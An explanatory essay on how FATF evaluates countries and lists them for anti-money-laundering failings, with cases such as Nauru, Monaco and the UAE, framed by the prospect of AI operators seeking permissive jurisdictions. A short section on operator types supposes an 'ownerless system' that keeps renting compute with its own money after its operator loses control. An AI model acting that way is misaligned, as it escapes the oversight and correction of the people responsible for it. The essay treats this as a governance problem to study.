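# Jurisdictional arbitrage by AI operators and the lessons of anti-money-laundering peer review

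## Background: havens, money laundering rules and AI compute

Jurisdictional arbitrage is the practice of placing an activity in the country whose rules or enforcement burden it least, while continuing to serve or affect people elsewhere. A haven, or permissive jurisdiction, is a country or territory that attracts outside business by offering weak rules, weak enforcement or secrecy. The best-known havens are financial, registering companies and banks for foreigners who want to pay less tax or hide where their money came from. Havens for artificial intelligence could emerge too, since the people who run AI systems also choose where to register a company, rent computers and open accounts.

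### A banking haven in the Pacific

Nauru, an island of about ten square miles and 12,000 people, was for some years an extreme example of a haven. Its phosphate was running out and it had lost most of its trust funds to waste, poor investments and fraud, so the government began selling passports and bank licences to foreigners. The US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, later proposed to shut Nauru's banks out of the American financial system. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measures Against the Country of Nauru* describes 400 licensed offshore banks whose only home was a wooden building of 1,000 square feet. Such banks, which have a licence but no physical presence anywhere, are called shell banks. Nauru commonly forbade its shell banks to deal in the local currency or with residents, so the island collected the fees while any harm the banks did fell on other countries.

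Nauru also sold secrecy. In July 2000, FinCEN warned American banks that the agency that licensed Nauru's banks was also available as their nominee shareholder or director, which kept the real owner's name off the papers. Nobody knows how much money went through these banks. One figure, $70 billion from Russian banks in 1998 alone, comes from a single official at Russia's central bank, who gave it to the *Washington Post*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Money Laundering* (2000) repeats it.

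In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and reviews countries against them, put Nauru on a public list of uncooperative countries. Nauru passed an anti-money-laundering law the following year, but the law did not apply to its offshore banks, which were the whole problem. FATF removed Nauru from the list in October 2005, and only after the country had abolished all 400 offshore banks, according to FinCEN's *Withdrawal of Advisories 21 and 21A* (2008).

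### Money laundering and the path of a payment

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. A drug dealer cannot easily buy a house with cash, because somebody will ask where it came from. So the dealer might mix the cash into a restaurant's takings, send the money to a company abroad, move it to a second company in a third country, and bring it home as a loan. Each time the money crosses a border, investigators need help from another country's police. In the 1980s many countries had no laws against laundering, and drug money disappeared into the financial system once it went abroad. *Financial Action Task Force 30 Years* (2019), FATF's own history, cites a United Nations estimate that drug proceeds worldwide were $300 billion in 1987. Estimates of the total laundered are rough. In 1998 Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund, thought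 the consensus range was probably 2 to 5 percent of world GDP.

Most of this money has to pass through banks, and across borders it usually has to pass through a particular kind of bank. A correspondent bank holds accounts and makes payments for a foreign bank, giving it access to a currency such as the dollar. Suppose an importer in a small country owes $50,000 to a machinery maker in South Korea. The importer's bank has no account with the Korean firm's bank, but it does keep a dollar account with a large bank in New York. CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, which brings together central banks, sets out the steps of such a payment:

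1. The importer's bank takes $50,000 from the importer's account and sends a payment message to the New York bank.
2. The New York bank takes $50,000 from the account that the importer's bank keeps with it.
3. If the Korean firm's bank also has an account there, the New York bank adds $50,000 to it. If not, it sends the money through a payment system to which both banks belong.
4. The Korean firm's bank receives a message that the money has arrived and credits the machinery maker.

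Banks make cross-border payments by changing entries in their books and sending each other messages, without moving cash. Where no single bank links the sender's bank to the recipient's, several correspondent banks pass the payment along in what CPMI calls a payment chain. Most cross-border payments went this way when CPMI collected its data, and the Cleveland Fed's *Cross-Border Payments for Heartland Banks* (2026) still describes it as the common method for transfers between bank accounts.

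The New York bank has never met the importer. FATF's standards require it to examine the business, reputation, quality of supervision and anti-laundering controls of the importer's bank. As CPMI explains, they do not normally require it to investigate each of that bank's customers. The New York bank therefore relies on the importer's bank to know who the customer is, and if the importer's bank is one of 400 in a wooden building, nobody in the chain knows. The New York bank can also close the account it holds for the importer's bank. That bank's customers then lose their way of paying in dollars unless it finds another correspondent.

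### Who the customer is

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a firm to establish who a customer is, who, if anyone, owns or controls them, and whether their activity fits their stated purpose. For an individual, a bank may only need to check a passport, ask about income and notice if, say, a schoolteacher's account starts receiving large transfers from abroad.

Companies are harder, because one company can own another. The account holder may be a trading firm owned by a second firm in another country, and the second firm's only director may be a lawyer who takes instructions by telephone. The lawyer is a human proxy, a real person who lends a name, signature or account to someone else. The bank is supposed to look past the lawyer and identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company or account.

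This part of the system has worked badly. In the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), thirty years after FATF's founding, its ministers conceded that few countries had fully shown that their authorities could get accurate and timely information on beneficial owners. In 2022, FATF tightened its rules on company ownership and added a definition of nominee shareholders and directors.

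### FATF: a body without a treaty

The leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. Its first 16 members were the seven governments, the European Commission and eight more countries, including Switzerland and Luxembourg, both then known for bank secrecy. Within a year it had produced 40 Recommendations, a list of the laws, regulations and police powers that a country should have for detecting, preventing and punishing laundering. In 1991 it began checking whether its members were following them. It extended its work to the financing of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and to the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2012.

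Task forces are meant to be temporary, but *When the FATF comes calling* (German, 2024) remarks that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) became an institution in its own right. In 2019 ministers gave it a mandate with no end date. FATF adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). Under them, each country chooses measures that suit its own legal system.

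FATF rests on a political commitment rather than a treaty, and its mandate "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Members promise to apply the Recommendations in full and to undergo published reviews by officials from other countries. Lawyers call this kind of arrangement soft law. Members make decisions by consensus, and in 2019 they included the United States, China and Russia. FATF does not investigate individual cases and cannot seize anyone's money, as it has had to explain in a public warning about fraudsters who use its name. Its secretariat in Paris had 65 people, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022).

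FATF's reach is nonetheless close to global. It encouraged the growth of regional bodies, now nine, whose members accept the same standards and reviews without becoming full FATF members. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations through these bodies or FATF itself. A commitment is easy for a government to make, as Nauru's first law showed. FATF therefore publishes the names of countries that fall short, including a "grey list" of those under increased monitoring, and largely leaves others to impose consequences. Zerden, reviewing a book on the subject by the political scientist Julia Morse, stresses that FATF does not order banks to restrict business with most of the countries it names, though banks do so on their own initiative.

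### What an AI system needs in order to run

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, which is a very large file of numbers. Each time the system answers, a computer has to work through all or a good part of those numbers for every word or fragment of a word it produces.

Large AI models are too big for most machines to run. A model of one trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A chip with 200 gigabytes of memory holds a fifth of that, so the operator needs at least five such chips, closely linked, to load the model. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws about ten kilowatts, as much as several households, and needs cooling because nearly all of that power turns into heat. Small models can run on a good desktop computer, which makes them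 much harder for a government to control.

Someone also has to house the server, keep it running and connect it to the internet. Large AI companies do some of this themselves. Most others either rent compute from a company known as a compute provider, usually as a cloud service, or pay a model's developer for each request without running the model themselves. Either way, the customer needs a card, a bank account or cryptocurrency to pay.

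The compute bill matters most for an autonomous AI system, one that pursues tasks over long periods, including buying services, with little or no human direction. Such a system works in a loop. The model reads the state of its task and writes an instruction, such as a search or a purchase. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model, which writes the next one. Each turn uses compute. If the system loses its chips, electricity, host or money, it stops running unless another copy is running elsewhere.

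These things need not be in one country. A firm can register in one state, rent chips in a second, pay from a bank in a third and serve users anywhere with an internet connection. The owners of Nauru's banks had the same freedom, but a shell bank needs only a licence and a correspondent account. Nauru, a poor island with intermittent electricity, could issue 400 bank licences but could not have hosted a large data centre, which needs power, cooling and imported chips. A country that only wants to register AI companies needs no more than Nauru had.

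### Three cases of AI operator

An AI operator is the person, company or state that runs an AI system and chooses where it is based and hosted. Governments face different problems depending on who the operator is.

The **relocating company** moves its registration or its data centre to a country with few rules and keeps selling to customers in the countries it left. It operates openly, so its name and probably its address are widely known. Other governments lack authority over it, and its host government prefers not to use the authority it has.

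The **hidden operator** is a person who runs an AI system through intermediaries, such as a shell company, a nominee director or an account in another person's name. Even if the compute provider is in a strict country and follows every rule, its records will show the wrong customer. Banks face the same problem in identifying beneficial owners and have not solved it. A lax country helps the hidden operator mainly by supplying the company or the nominee.

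The **ownerless system** acts without a responsible human, so strictly it has no AI operator. Its former operator may have died, lost interest or lost control, while the system keeps renting compute with money it holds or earns. Anti-money-laundering law offers little guidance here, because KYC checks rest on the assumption that a chain of companies, however long, ends in a human whom a court can fine or imprison, and in this case it ends in software.

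Some proposals for AI governance would copy FATF more or less directly. Its reviews and lists look easy enough to copy, but the pressure from governments and banks that gives them force would be harder to reproduce. Nauru's banks needed accounts at foreign banks to be of much use to anyone, and the foreign banks could close those accounts. For similar pressure to work on a country that shelters AI operators, the country would have to depend just as heavily on something from abroad, whether chips, cloud services or payments, and the suppliers would have to be willing to withhold it.

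## How countries evaluate each other's anti-money-laundering systems

FATF borrows officials from other governments to evaluate a country, rather than keeping a permanent staff of inspectors. These officials study the country's laws, spend about three weeks there and write a report, which FATF's members debate. FATF calls this a mutual evaluation, and every member has to supply assessors and be evaluated itself.

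FATF evaluated the United States in 2026, jointly with its regional bodies for Asia and the Pacific and for the Caribbean (FATF, 2026). The assessors visited from 9 to 27 March, the plenary (the meeting of all FATF's members) adopted their report in October, and FATF published it on 1 December (Pycraft, 2026). The work had begun long before the visit, on a timetable that FATF sets for every country in its current round (FATF, 2024).

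### The assessors and the written evidence

FATF's plenary decides the order of evaluations. It first considers the time since a country's last evaluation, aiming for a gap of five to eleven years, and then the country's laundering risk and the size of its economy and financial sector. At least seven months before a visit, FATF's president normally confirms a team of five or six assessors. The team must include a legal expert, a financial expert and someone from law enforcement, and every assessor must have passed a training course. FATF tries to include one person who has done an evaluation before, which suggests that many assessors have not. A formula sets how many assessors each member must supply, and a member that has not met its quota when the round ends in June 2031 will have to pay for the shortfall.

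The country sends its written evidence in two parts. Seven months before the visit (about August 2025 for the United States), it explains what laundering risks it faces and how its laws have changed since the last evaluation. About four months before the visit, it sends evidence that the laws work, such as statistics and finished court cases. The burden of proof is on the country, so a government that keeps no figures on prosecutions will struggle to get a good rating in that area.

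FATF also asks other governments how the country under review responds to their requests for help. A prosecutor who has waited two years for bank records can report the delay. The country sees these comments and may answer them.

The assessors do most of their review of a country's laws before they visit. They send the country a first legal analysis five months before the visit and a second, with provisional ratings, three months before. Only measures in force by the end of the visit count, which gives governments a good reason to hurry pending bills through parliament in the preceding months.

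### The visit, the drafts and the debate

During the visit, the assessors spend nine or ten days meeting ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. They can ask to meet the firms without government officials present, since a banker may be reluctant to criticise the regulator in front of its staff. FATF also asks the host government to guard against listening devices where the assessors deliberate. The assessors then spend two or three days drafting, and provide a written summary of their main findings at the closing meeting.

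At least 29 weeks pass between the end of the visit and the plenary debate:

1. The assessors take about five weeks to write a first draft with proposed ratings, and the country has four weeks to comment.
2. The assessors spend four weeks revising it. Usually three reviewers, from countries other than the assessors' own, then check the new draft for errors and for consistency with earlier reports. They can comment but cannot change the text.
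3. At least nine weeks before the plenary, the assessors and the country meet to settle what they can.
4. Six weeks before the plenary, every delegation receives the draft. Delegations have two weeks to send comments, and the chairs of a working group pick out the issues most worth debating, usually five and never more than seven.
5. The plenary discusses the report for three or four hours and adopts it, with any changes on which there is consensus.
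6. After a last check for quality and consistency, FATF publishes the report.

The country can argue with its assessors at nearly all of these steps. The consensus rule protects the assessors somewhat, because a government that dislikes a rating has to persuade everyone present to change it.

### Passing on law and failing on results

An evaluation produces two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, FATF rates the country on each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. These ratings depend on whether the necessary laws, powers and institutions exist and are in force. FATF also rates the country's effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 Immediate Outcomes, which are the results a working system should produce. They cover the understanding of risk, cooperation with other countries, supervision of banks and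 of other businesses, company ownership, financial intelligence, the prosecution of launderers, confiscation, and action against the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction.

Suppose a country passes a law that requires estate agents to identify their buyers and report suspicious sales. If the wording matches the Recommendations, the country earns a good technical rating. But if, five years later, nobody has inspected an estate agent and the whole profession has filed only three reports, the country deserves a low rating for supervising businesses outside the financial sector, even though the law is still in place and well drafted.

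Belgium has a milder version of the same gap between laws and results. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) says the country's laws are largely in line with the Recommendations, after reforms since its previous evaluation in 2015. According to *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025), by ACAMS, an association of anti-laundering specialists, Belgium was compliant or largely compliant on 33 of the 40 Recommendations, but its results were rated substantial on only two of the 11 outcomes and moderate on the other nine. In 2015, according to FATF's *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, it had four substantial ratings and seven moderate ones. Belgium's ratings for results therefore fell while its laws improved, though some of the drop may come from stricter marking, because FATF had revised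 its tests in between.

FATF was slow to start measuring results. In its first years, members filled in a yes-or-no questionnaire on whether they had adopted each Recommendation. Assessors later visited countries, but they looked mainly for the right laws. FATF made effectiveness a main subject of the evaluation only in the fourth round, which began in 2014. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that in 2022 FATF found satisfactory technical compliance in 76 percent of countries, up from 36 percent in 2012, but satisfactory effectiveness in only 21 percent. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, FATF found that businesses outside finance did not understand their risks, that information on who owns companies was poor, and that there was too little investigation and prosecution.

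Some gap between the two figures was to be expected, because a government can copy a neighbour's law in a few months but needs years to train investigators and to persuade lawyers to report their own clients.

### What the ratings lead to

After the plenary adopts a report, the ratings determine the type of follow-up. Countries with good ratings go into regular follow-up and report on their own progress after about three years. Those that need major improvements go into enhanced follow-up, where experts from other countries check their claims of progress. Both groups work from a list of Key Recommended Actions, normally no more than two or three for each outcome rated moderate or low. FATF's president sends the list to the responsible minister. Countries that have not dealt with the list after three years automatically face further measures, which according to FATF (2022) can include a public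 statement of concern.

The countries with the worst ratings go to the International Co-operation Review Group, whose review can end in a place on the grey list or the black list. In the fourth round, any one of these results was enough to send a country there:

- a rating of partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations
- the same poor ratings on three or more of six basic Recommendations, which deal with the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions
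- a low or moderate rating on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low
- a low rating on six or more outcomes

Belgium's nine moderate ratings would not have met those criteria, because none of its ratings was low. FATF revised the process for the fifth round to focus its lists on the countries that pose the greatest risk to international finance. A country now enters active review only if it meets the referral criteria and also crosses a separate priority threshold. An FATF member that meets the criteria but falls short of the threshold reports back after about three years, like countries in ordinary follow-up.

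### The fifth round and the American report

FATF began its fifth round in 2024. Countries are now evaluated every six years, while earlier rounds took about a decade, according to AML Intelligence, a trade publication. FATF also rates the supervision of banks separately from the supervision of other businesses, so good bank supervision can no longer obscure poor supervision of lawyers and estate agents. FATF adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). Malaysia improved on both law and results, according to Moody's, which sells compliance services, in RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review*. FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 (FATF, 2026), with the International Monetary Fund leading the Austrian evaluation, and followed with reports on Canada and Türkiye in June.

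The American report is almost the reverse of Belgium's. According to Pycraft, the United States was compliant or largely compliant on only 30 of the 40 Recommendations, yet it was rated high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes. FATF praised its financial intelligence, law enforcement, bank supervision, asset recovery and sanctions. Apparently a country with capable investigators can get good results despite gaps in its laws, at least in some areas.

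The other two outcomes were rated low. One was the supervision of businesses outside finance, because American lawyers, accountants, estate agents and the firms that set up companies are still not subject to the full set of anti-laundering duties. The other was company ownership, which FATF had also rated low in 2016. The United States had partly fixed this by requiring companies, from January 2024, to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which received about 15 million reports from domestic companies. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies. The original rule would have covered 32 million companies, while the narrower rule that the assessors examined covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. In August 2026, after the assessors' visit, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the data it already held on Americans.

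FATF asked the United States to end the exemption for US persons and placed the country in enhanced follow-up, which is different from the grey list. In early November, before the report was public, the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. The following month, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) gave trade-press readers nearly the opposite impression. The report contains 51 ratings, so a reader can find support for either account, but most voters will not read either one.

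### Criticisms of the process

Tom Keatinge collected the main complaints in *It's Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force*, a 2019 commentary written when FATF had just announced a review of its own methods. It was published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank where he was then director of financial crime research. Much of the fifth round seems to address complaints of this kind, though FATF did not accept all of them.

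One complaint was the burden of being evaluated. Britain can assign a large staff to prepare, but a poor country may have to take the few officials it has away from their regular work, and then translate everything into English. FATF concedes in its *Handout 5th Round Procedures* that the process is complex and time-consuming. It now re-examines a Recommendation only where the country's law or the standard has changed, or where the assessors doubt the old rating. It also asks assessors to keep reports to 100 pages, plus an annex of up to 60. Belgium's report ran to 309 pages. These changes help, but countries will also be evaluated more often.

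Keatinge also objected to treating every country alike. A small failing in London matters far more to global finance than a larger one in Uganda, yet FATF evaluated the UK and Uganda in the same way and at the same long intervals. A related complaint is that governments pass whatever laws the assessors will look for and then don't use them. FATF has responded by giving more weight to results, considering risk when it schedules evaluations, and having assessors agree in advance where to look hardest. I expect the 11 outcomes to be harder to fake than compliance with the 40 Recommendations, but assessing them takes much more judgement, so the evaluations depend more on the quality of the assessors.

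He also criticized the use of part-time assessors. Many did the work on evenings and weekends, on top of their regular jobs, and some took part in only one evaluation. He wanted a dedicated professional staff. FATF kept its borrowed officials, and relies on compulsory training, outside reviewers and the quotas to improve their work. A full-time staff might well be more consistent, but it would cost more, and peers would no longer do the reviews.

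His most serious charge was political bargaining. Until FATF put Iceland on its watchlist in 2019, it had censured none of its own members in that round, despite serious failings in several, but had readily censured countries that belonged only to the regional bodies. He proposed that an independent panel review the findings instead of the plenary. FATF has since listed larger members, including South Africa, which came off the grey list in October 2025. However, the plenary still makes the final decision on every report, and governments that must face each other's assessors in a few years have an obvious motive to be lenient.

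### Learning or fear

Political scientists disagree about why governments cooperate with these evaluations. The usual explanation is that they fear being listed and losing business. A rival view, experimentalist governance, holds that peer learning and professional networks explain more, and that threats serve mainly to keep governments talking to each other. In this view, members agree on broad goals, each country pursues them in its own way, officials from other countries compare the results, and members revise the goals based on what they learn.

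FATF's history offers some support. In its first decade, FATF had no formal policy for enforcing its standards, and some early delegates explicitly rejected blacklists, but members still agreed on the Recommendations and submitted to visits. FATF later put pressure on Turkey, which had not made money laundering a crime, and Austria, where banks still offered anonymous accounts. It applied the pressure in stages and relented once the two governments engaged with it again, before either fully complied. Reviewers also learn from the countries they review. Mexican and American delegates have described getting ratings raised by persuading their reviewers that a domestic law marked as non-compliant was closer to the standard than it first appeared.

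Interviews with delegates in the 2010s are harder to interpret. Most delegates said knowledge and persuasion mattered most, then quickly added that the threat of enforcement was necessary too. None could name a country whose economy blacklisting had harmed. Supporters of the learning view take this as evidence that threats matter less than people suppose, but a finance minister who believes that blacklisting will ruin the banks will act on that belief whether or not it is true. Delegates are also likely to think well of a professional network in which they have spent years.

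Learning probably explains much of the improvement in written law, where officials can borrow what worked elsewhere, but it explains the American record on company ownership much less well. American officials have taken part in FATF since 1989 and knew what the standard required. Their government built a register to meet the standard, then exempted nearly all the companies it was meant to cover.

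## How a country is put on the grey list and gets off it

FATF published its first blacklist in June 2000, and the disputes it caused shaped much of today's procedure. FATF now keeps two lists and updates them in February, June and October. A country usually goes on the grey list after a poor evaluation and a one-year grace period, and gets off it by completing a plan agreed with FATF. The six countries that left the grey list in 2026 had spent between 20 months and four years on it.

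### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

In the 1990s FATF worked mainly on its own members. As they tightened their laws, launderers could move money to places outside the group. In February 2000 FATF agreed on 25 criteria for identifying what it called Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories. The criteria covered problems such as shell banks, secrecy laws that kept records from investigators, and refusal to help foreign police. FATF reviewed 47 places and named 23 of them, 15 in June 2000 and eight more in 2001.

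The first 15 included well-known havens such as the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas, Liechtenstein and Nauru, but also Israel, Russia and the Philippines, which few people would have called havens. Israel, which had no law against money laundering, passed one within two months. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama changed their laws quickly enough to come off the list after a year.

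The Philippines took longer to get off the list. Its Congress passed a law in September 2001, just before a deadline after which FATF members would have restricted business with the country, a step called countermeasures. But the law required banks to report only transactions above four million pesos, then nearly $80,000. FATF objected and threatened countermeasures again, and in March 2003 Congress cut the threshold to 500,000 pesos. FATF removed the country from the list in 2005. Of the 23 listed countries, FATF called for countermeasures against only three (Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar), and Myanmar was the last to leave the list, in October 2006.

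All 23 countries changed their laws, so FATF regards the exercise as a success. Many of the countries resented it. They had no part in writing the criteria, and FATF named them without fully evaluating each one. FATF also applied the exercise only to non-members, although some members, such as Austria, had serious failings. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, to which most of the listed countries belonged, disliked the coercion. In 2002 they agreed to assess countries jointly with FATF under a common method. FATF agreed to name no new countries during a one-year trial, and it never added another to that list.

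FATF soon resumed naming countries, but in a different form. It issued a warning about Iran in 2007, adopted a new review procedure in 2009, and from 2010 published lists of countries that had agreed to a plan and countries that had not. Until 2015 an intermediate category, the dark-grey list, covered countries that refused a plan or fell behind on one. FATF has since softened its wording. It now describes grey-listed countries as actively working with it and says it does not ask banks to apply extra checks to them.

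### From a poor evaluation to a listing

Most countries enter the process because of poor evaluation ratings. A country can also enter if it refuses to join a regional body, refuses to let its evaluation be published, or is nominated by an FATF member or a regional body over a specific risk. The United States and several European allies nominated Pakistan in 2018, mainly over terrorist financing. Pakistan spent more than four years on the grey list and had to complete 34 actions. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of the ruling party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list, which did not help FATF's reputation as a technical body.

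A country referred because of its ratings first gets a one-year observation period, according to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*. It can use that year to fix its problems before FATF names it publicly. If it makes too little progress, a regional group of reviewers drafts an action plan in consultation with the government, according to *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025), a guide hosted by Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority. The government then makes a "high-level political commitment" to complete the plan by set dates, and FATF adds the country to the grey list. In that sense, every country on the list has agreed to its action plan, though a government that refuses risks the black list.

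The four countries that FATF added in 2026 had received their evaluation reports between 17 and 20 months earlier. Some governments use this time to act on the recommendations. Kuwait had made significant progress on the vast majority of its evaluators' recommendations by the time FATF listed it in February 2026, and its plan had only three items left. In June, FATF gave Iraq a plan with nine items (FATF, 2026).

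The plans have a lot in common. Twelve of the 18 countries now on the list still have to improve their information on who really owns companies, or punish people who fail to supply it. Most must also show more investigations or prosecutions of money laundering. This is easy to check, which is presumably why FATF asks for it, but prosecutors can raise the count by charging couriers and small dealers while leaving bankers and company agents alone. FATF tries to prevent this by asking for cases that match the country's risks. Bolivia, for example, has to pursue money laundering linked to other serious crimes as well as corruption and drug trafficking.

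### Progress reports, the visit and the black list

A listed country reports its progress at FATF's meetings, although it can defer a report if no deadline is close. When FATF decides that the country has "substantially completed" its plan, it sends a team to check that the reforms have begun, that the authorities are keeping them up and that the government still supports them. If the team is satisfied, the next plenary normally removes the country, without anyone having to show that less dirty money is passing through it. The country's regional body then takes over the monitoring.

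The visit can hold up a removal for years. Syria and Yemen have been on the list since February 2010. FATF decided in June 2014 that both had completed their plans, but neither has been safe enough for a visit. In June 2026 a public health emergency put the Democratic Republic of the Congo's visit in doubt, but FATF removed the country from the list in October.

By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories, publicly identified 112 and removed 85 of those after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. The page cites these figures as evidence that the process is effective. The totals show that most governments eventually do what FATF asks, but FATF both writes the plans and judges whether countries have completed them.

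Countries that miss their deadlines rarely face an automatic penalty. By June 2026, the deadlines for Cameroon, Haiti, South Sudan and Vietnam had all passed. FATF encouraged Cameroon and Haiti to continue, noted South Sudan's limited progress, and strongly urged Vietnam to act quickly because its deadlines had expired in May 2025. In October, FATF went further and put Vietnam on notice for slow reform, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

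FATF put Myanmar on the grey list in February 2020. Myanmar's deadlines expired in September 2021, and FATF moved it to the black list in October 2022. Vietnam has already had more time than Myanmar did. But Vietnam's government still cooperates, whereas Myanmar's army seized power while the country was on the grey list. Vietnam is also a major exporter, and its trading partners would not want the disruption of a black listing. FATF has not said how much weight, if any, it gives to these factors.

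The black list has two levels of severity. For Myanmar, FATF asks countries to make their banks apply enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and transactions. For North Korea and Iran, it also asks for countermeasures, such as refusing to let those countries' banks open branches. Iran agreed to a plan in 2016, and FATF suspended the countermeasures against it. FATF restored them in full in February 2020 because Iran had not ratified two treaties, one on terrorist financing and one on organised crime.

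### The lists after October 2026

In October 2025 FATF removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa and added nobody, as New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs recorded in DIA's *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). That left 20 countries and territories on the grey list. It changed again at each of the three meetings in 2026:

| Meeting | Added | Removed | Total afterwards |
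|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | none | 22 |
| June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October 2026 | none | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

The 18 that remain are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen. The black list did not change in October. It consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to a FinCEN notice to American banks reprinted in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

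Most of these countries are not financial centres. A haven with rich clients and competent officials has more to lose from being listed and is better able to get off the list. FATF has recently listed and then delisted two such havens.

### Monaco

Monaco has fewer than 40,000 residents and a large private banking industry. In 2023 MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering body, published a critical evaluation of Monaco, and FATF put the country on the grey list in June 2024. The concerns were more about results than legislation, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026).

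Monaco's action plan had six parts. The country had to better understand how people launder the proceeds of tax fraud committed abroad, and ask other countries more often to find and seize criminal assets. It had to punish banks and companies that broke the rules, including those on beneficial ownership. It also had to give its financial intelligence unit more staff, speed up its courts and seize more suspected criminal property. The first two parts matter most for a haven, because its secrecy usually harms foreign tax offices and police.

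Monaco's government expanded its financial security authority from about 20 staff to nearly 80 over four years and added magistrates to the public prosecutor's office. In 2026 the authority fined UBS €6 million for compliance failings and another bank €1 million. The UBS fine was large by Monaco's standards but less than a day's profit for a bank that big. FATF accepted progress reports in October 2025 and February 2026, declared the plan substantially complete in June, sent its team, and removed Monaco from the grey list on 30 October.

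FATF credited Monaco with progress on all six items, but its June statement gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many more requests Monaco sent abroad or how much property it seized. The government still has to finish its third national risk assessment and prepare for its next MONEYVAL evaluation. Monaco also remains on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*), and EU banks must still apply enhanced due diligence to business there. The European Commission normally follows FATF's removals some months later, so the delay is only weak evidence that it doubts Monaco's reforms.

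### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a much larger centre, with a big trade in gold and property as well as banking. FATF's 2020 evaluation found few prosecutions for money laundering, particularly in Dubai. It also found 39 company registries across the mainland and dozens of free zones, which have their own business rules. A person turned away by one registry could try another. FATF grey-listed the country in March 2022.

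The plan had seven items. The UAE had to:

- send more requests for help to foreign investigators
- make estate agents, gold dealers and similar businesses understand their risks
- get more and better reports of suspicious transactions
- learn how criminals were using its companies
- strengthen its financial intelligence unit
- investigate and prosecute more laundering cases
- detect the evasion of sanctions

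The UAE had already set up a national office in 2021 to coordinate the work. From July 2022 it required estate agents and lawyers to report property purchases that involved cryptocurrency or at least 55,000 dirhams (about $15,000) in cash. By the government's count, fines for breaking anti-laundering rules rose from 76 million dirhams in 2022 to more than 249 million in the first ten months of 2023. In December 2023 the UAE extradited Sanjay Shah, a British trader whom Denmark accused of a tax fraud worth more than $1 billion. FATF took the UAE off the grey list in February 2024, less than two years after putting it on.

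Critics thought FATF had taken the UAE off the list too soon. The UAE had arrested two of the Gupta brothers, businessmen whom South Africa wanted to try for corruption, but a court refused to extradite them in 2023. Russian money had poured into Dubai after the invasion of Ukraine. In May 2024 journalists from more than 70 news organisations published Dubai Unlocked, an investigation of leaked property records that found fugitives, alleged criminals and people under sanctions owned homes in the city. The records dated mostly from 2020 and 2022, so they show the size of the problem that the two-year plan was meant to fix, but are little evidence of whether the reforms were working by the time FATF decided.

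The European Parliament shared some of these doubts. In April 2024 it blocked a Commission proposal to take the UAE off the EU's own high-risk list. The Commission tried again in June 2025, shortly after the EU and the UAE had opened trade negotiations, and Parliament let the change through. The same regulation added Monaco to the list.

I find the UAE's removal harder to defend than Monaco's. FATF had asked for a sustained increase in prosecutions, and complicated laundering cases often take longer than two years to reach a verdict. The next full evaluation, with a visit scheduled for 2026, should show more clearly whether the change lasted.

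### Who is listed and who is not

None of the 18 countries and territories on the grey list is an FATF member in its own right. Six of them were on the United Nations' list of least developed countries when the plenary met in October: Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen. FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country, China or India.

Weak states would probably fill much of the grey list even if nobody cheated, because a government that cannot pay its police is likely to get poor ratings for financial investigation. A weak state such as South Sudan can be listed even though very little of the world's dirty money needs to pass through it.

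FATF acknowledged the problem in October 2024, when it changed how it chooses which poorly rated countries to review first. Under FATF (2024), a country gets priority if it is an FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if its financial sector has assets above $10 billion (previously $5 billion). FATF leaves out the least developed countries unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and those that do enter the process can have a two-year observation period, according to a statement quoted by ThePrint.

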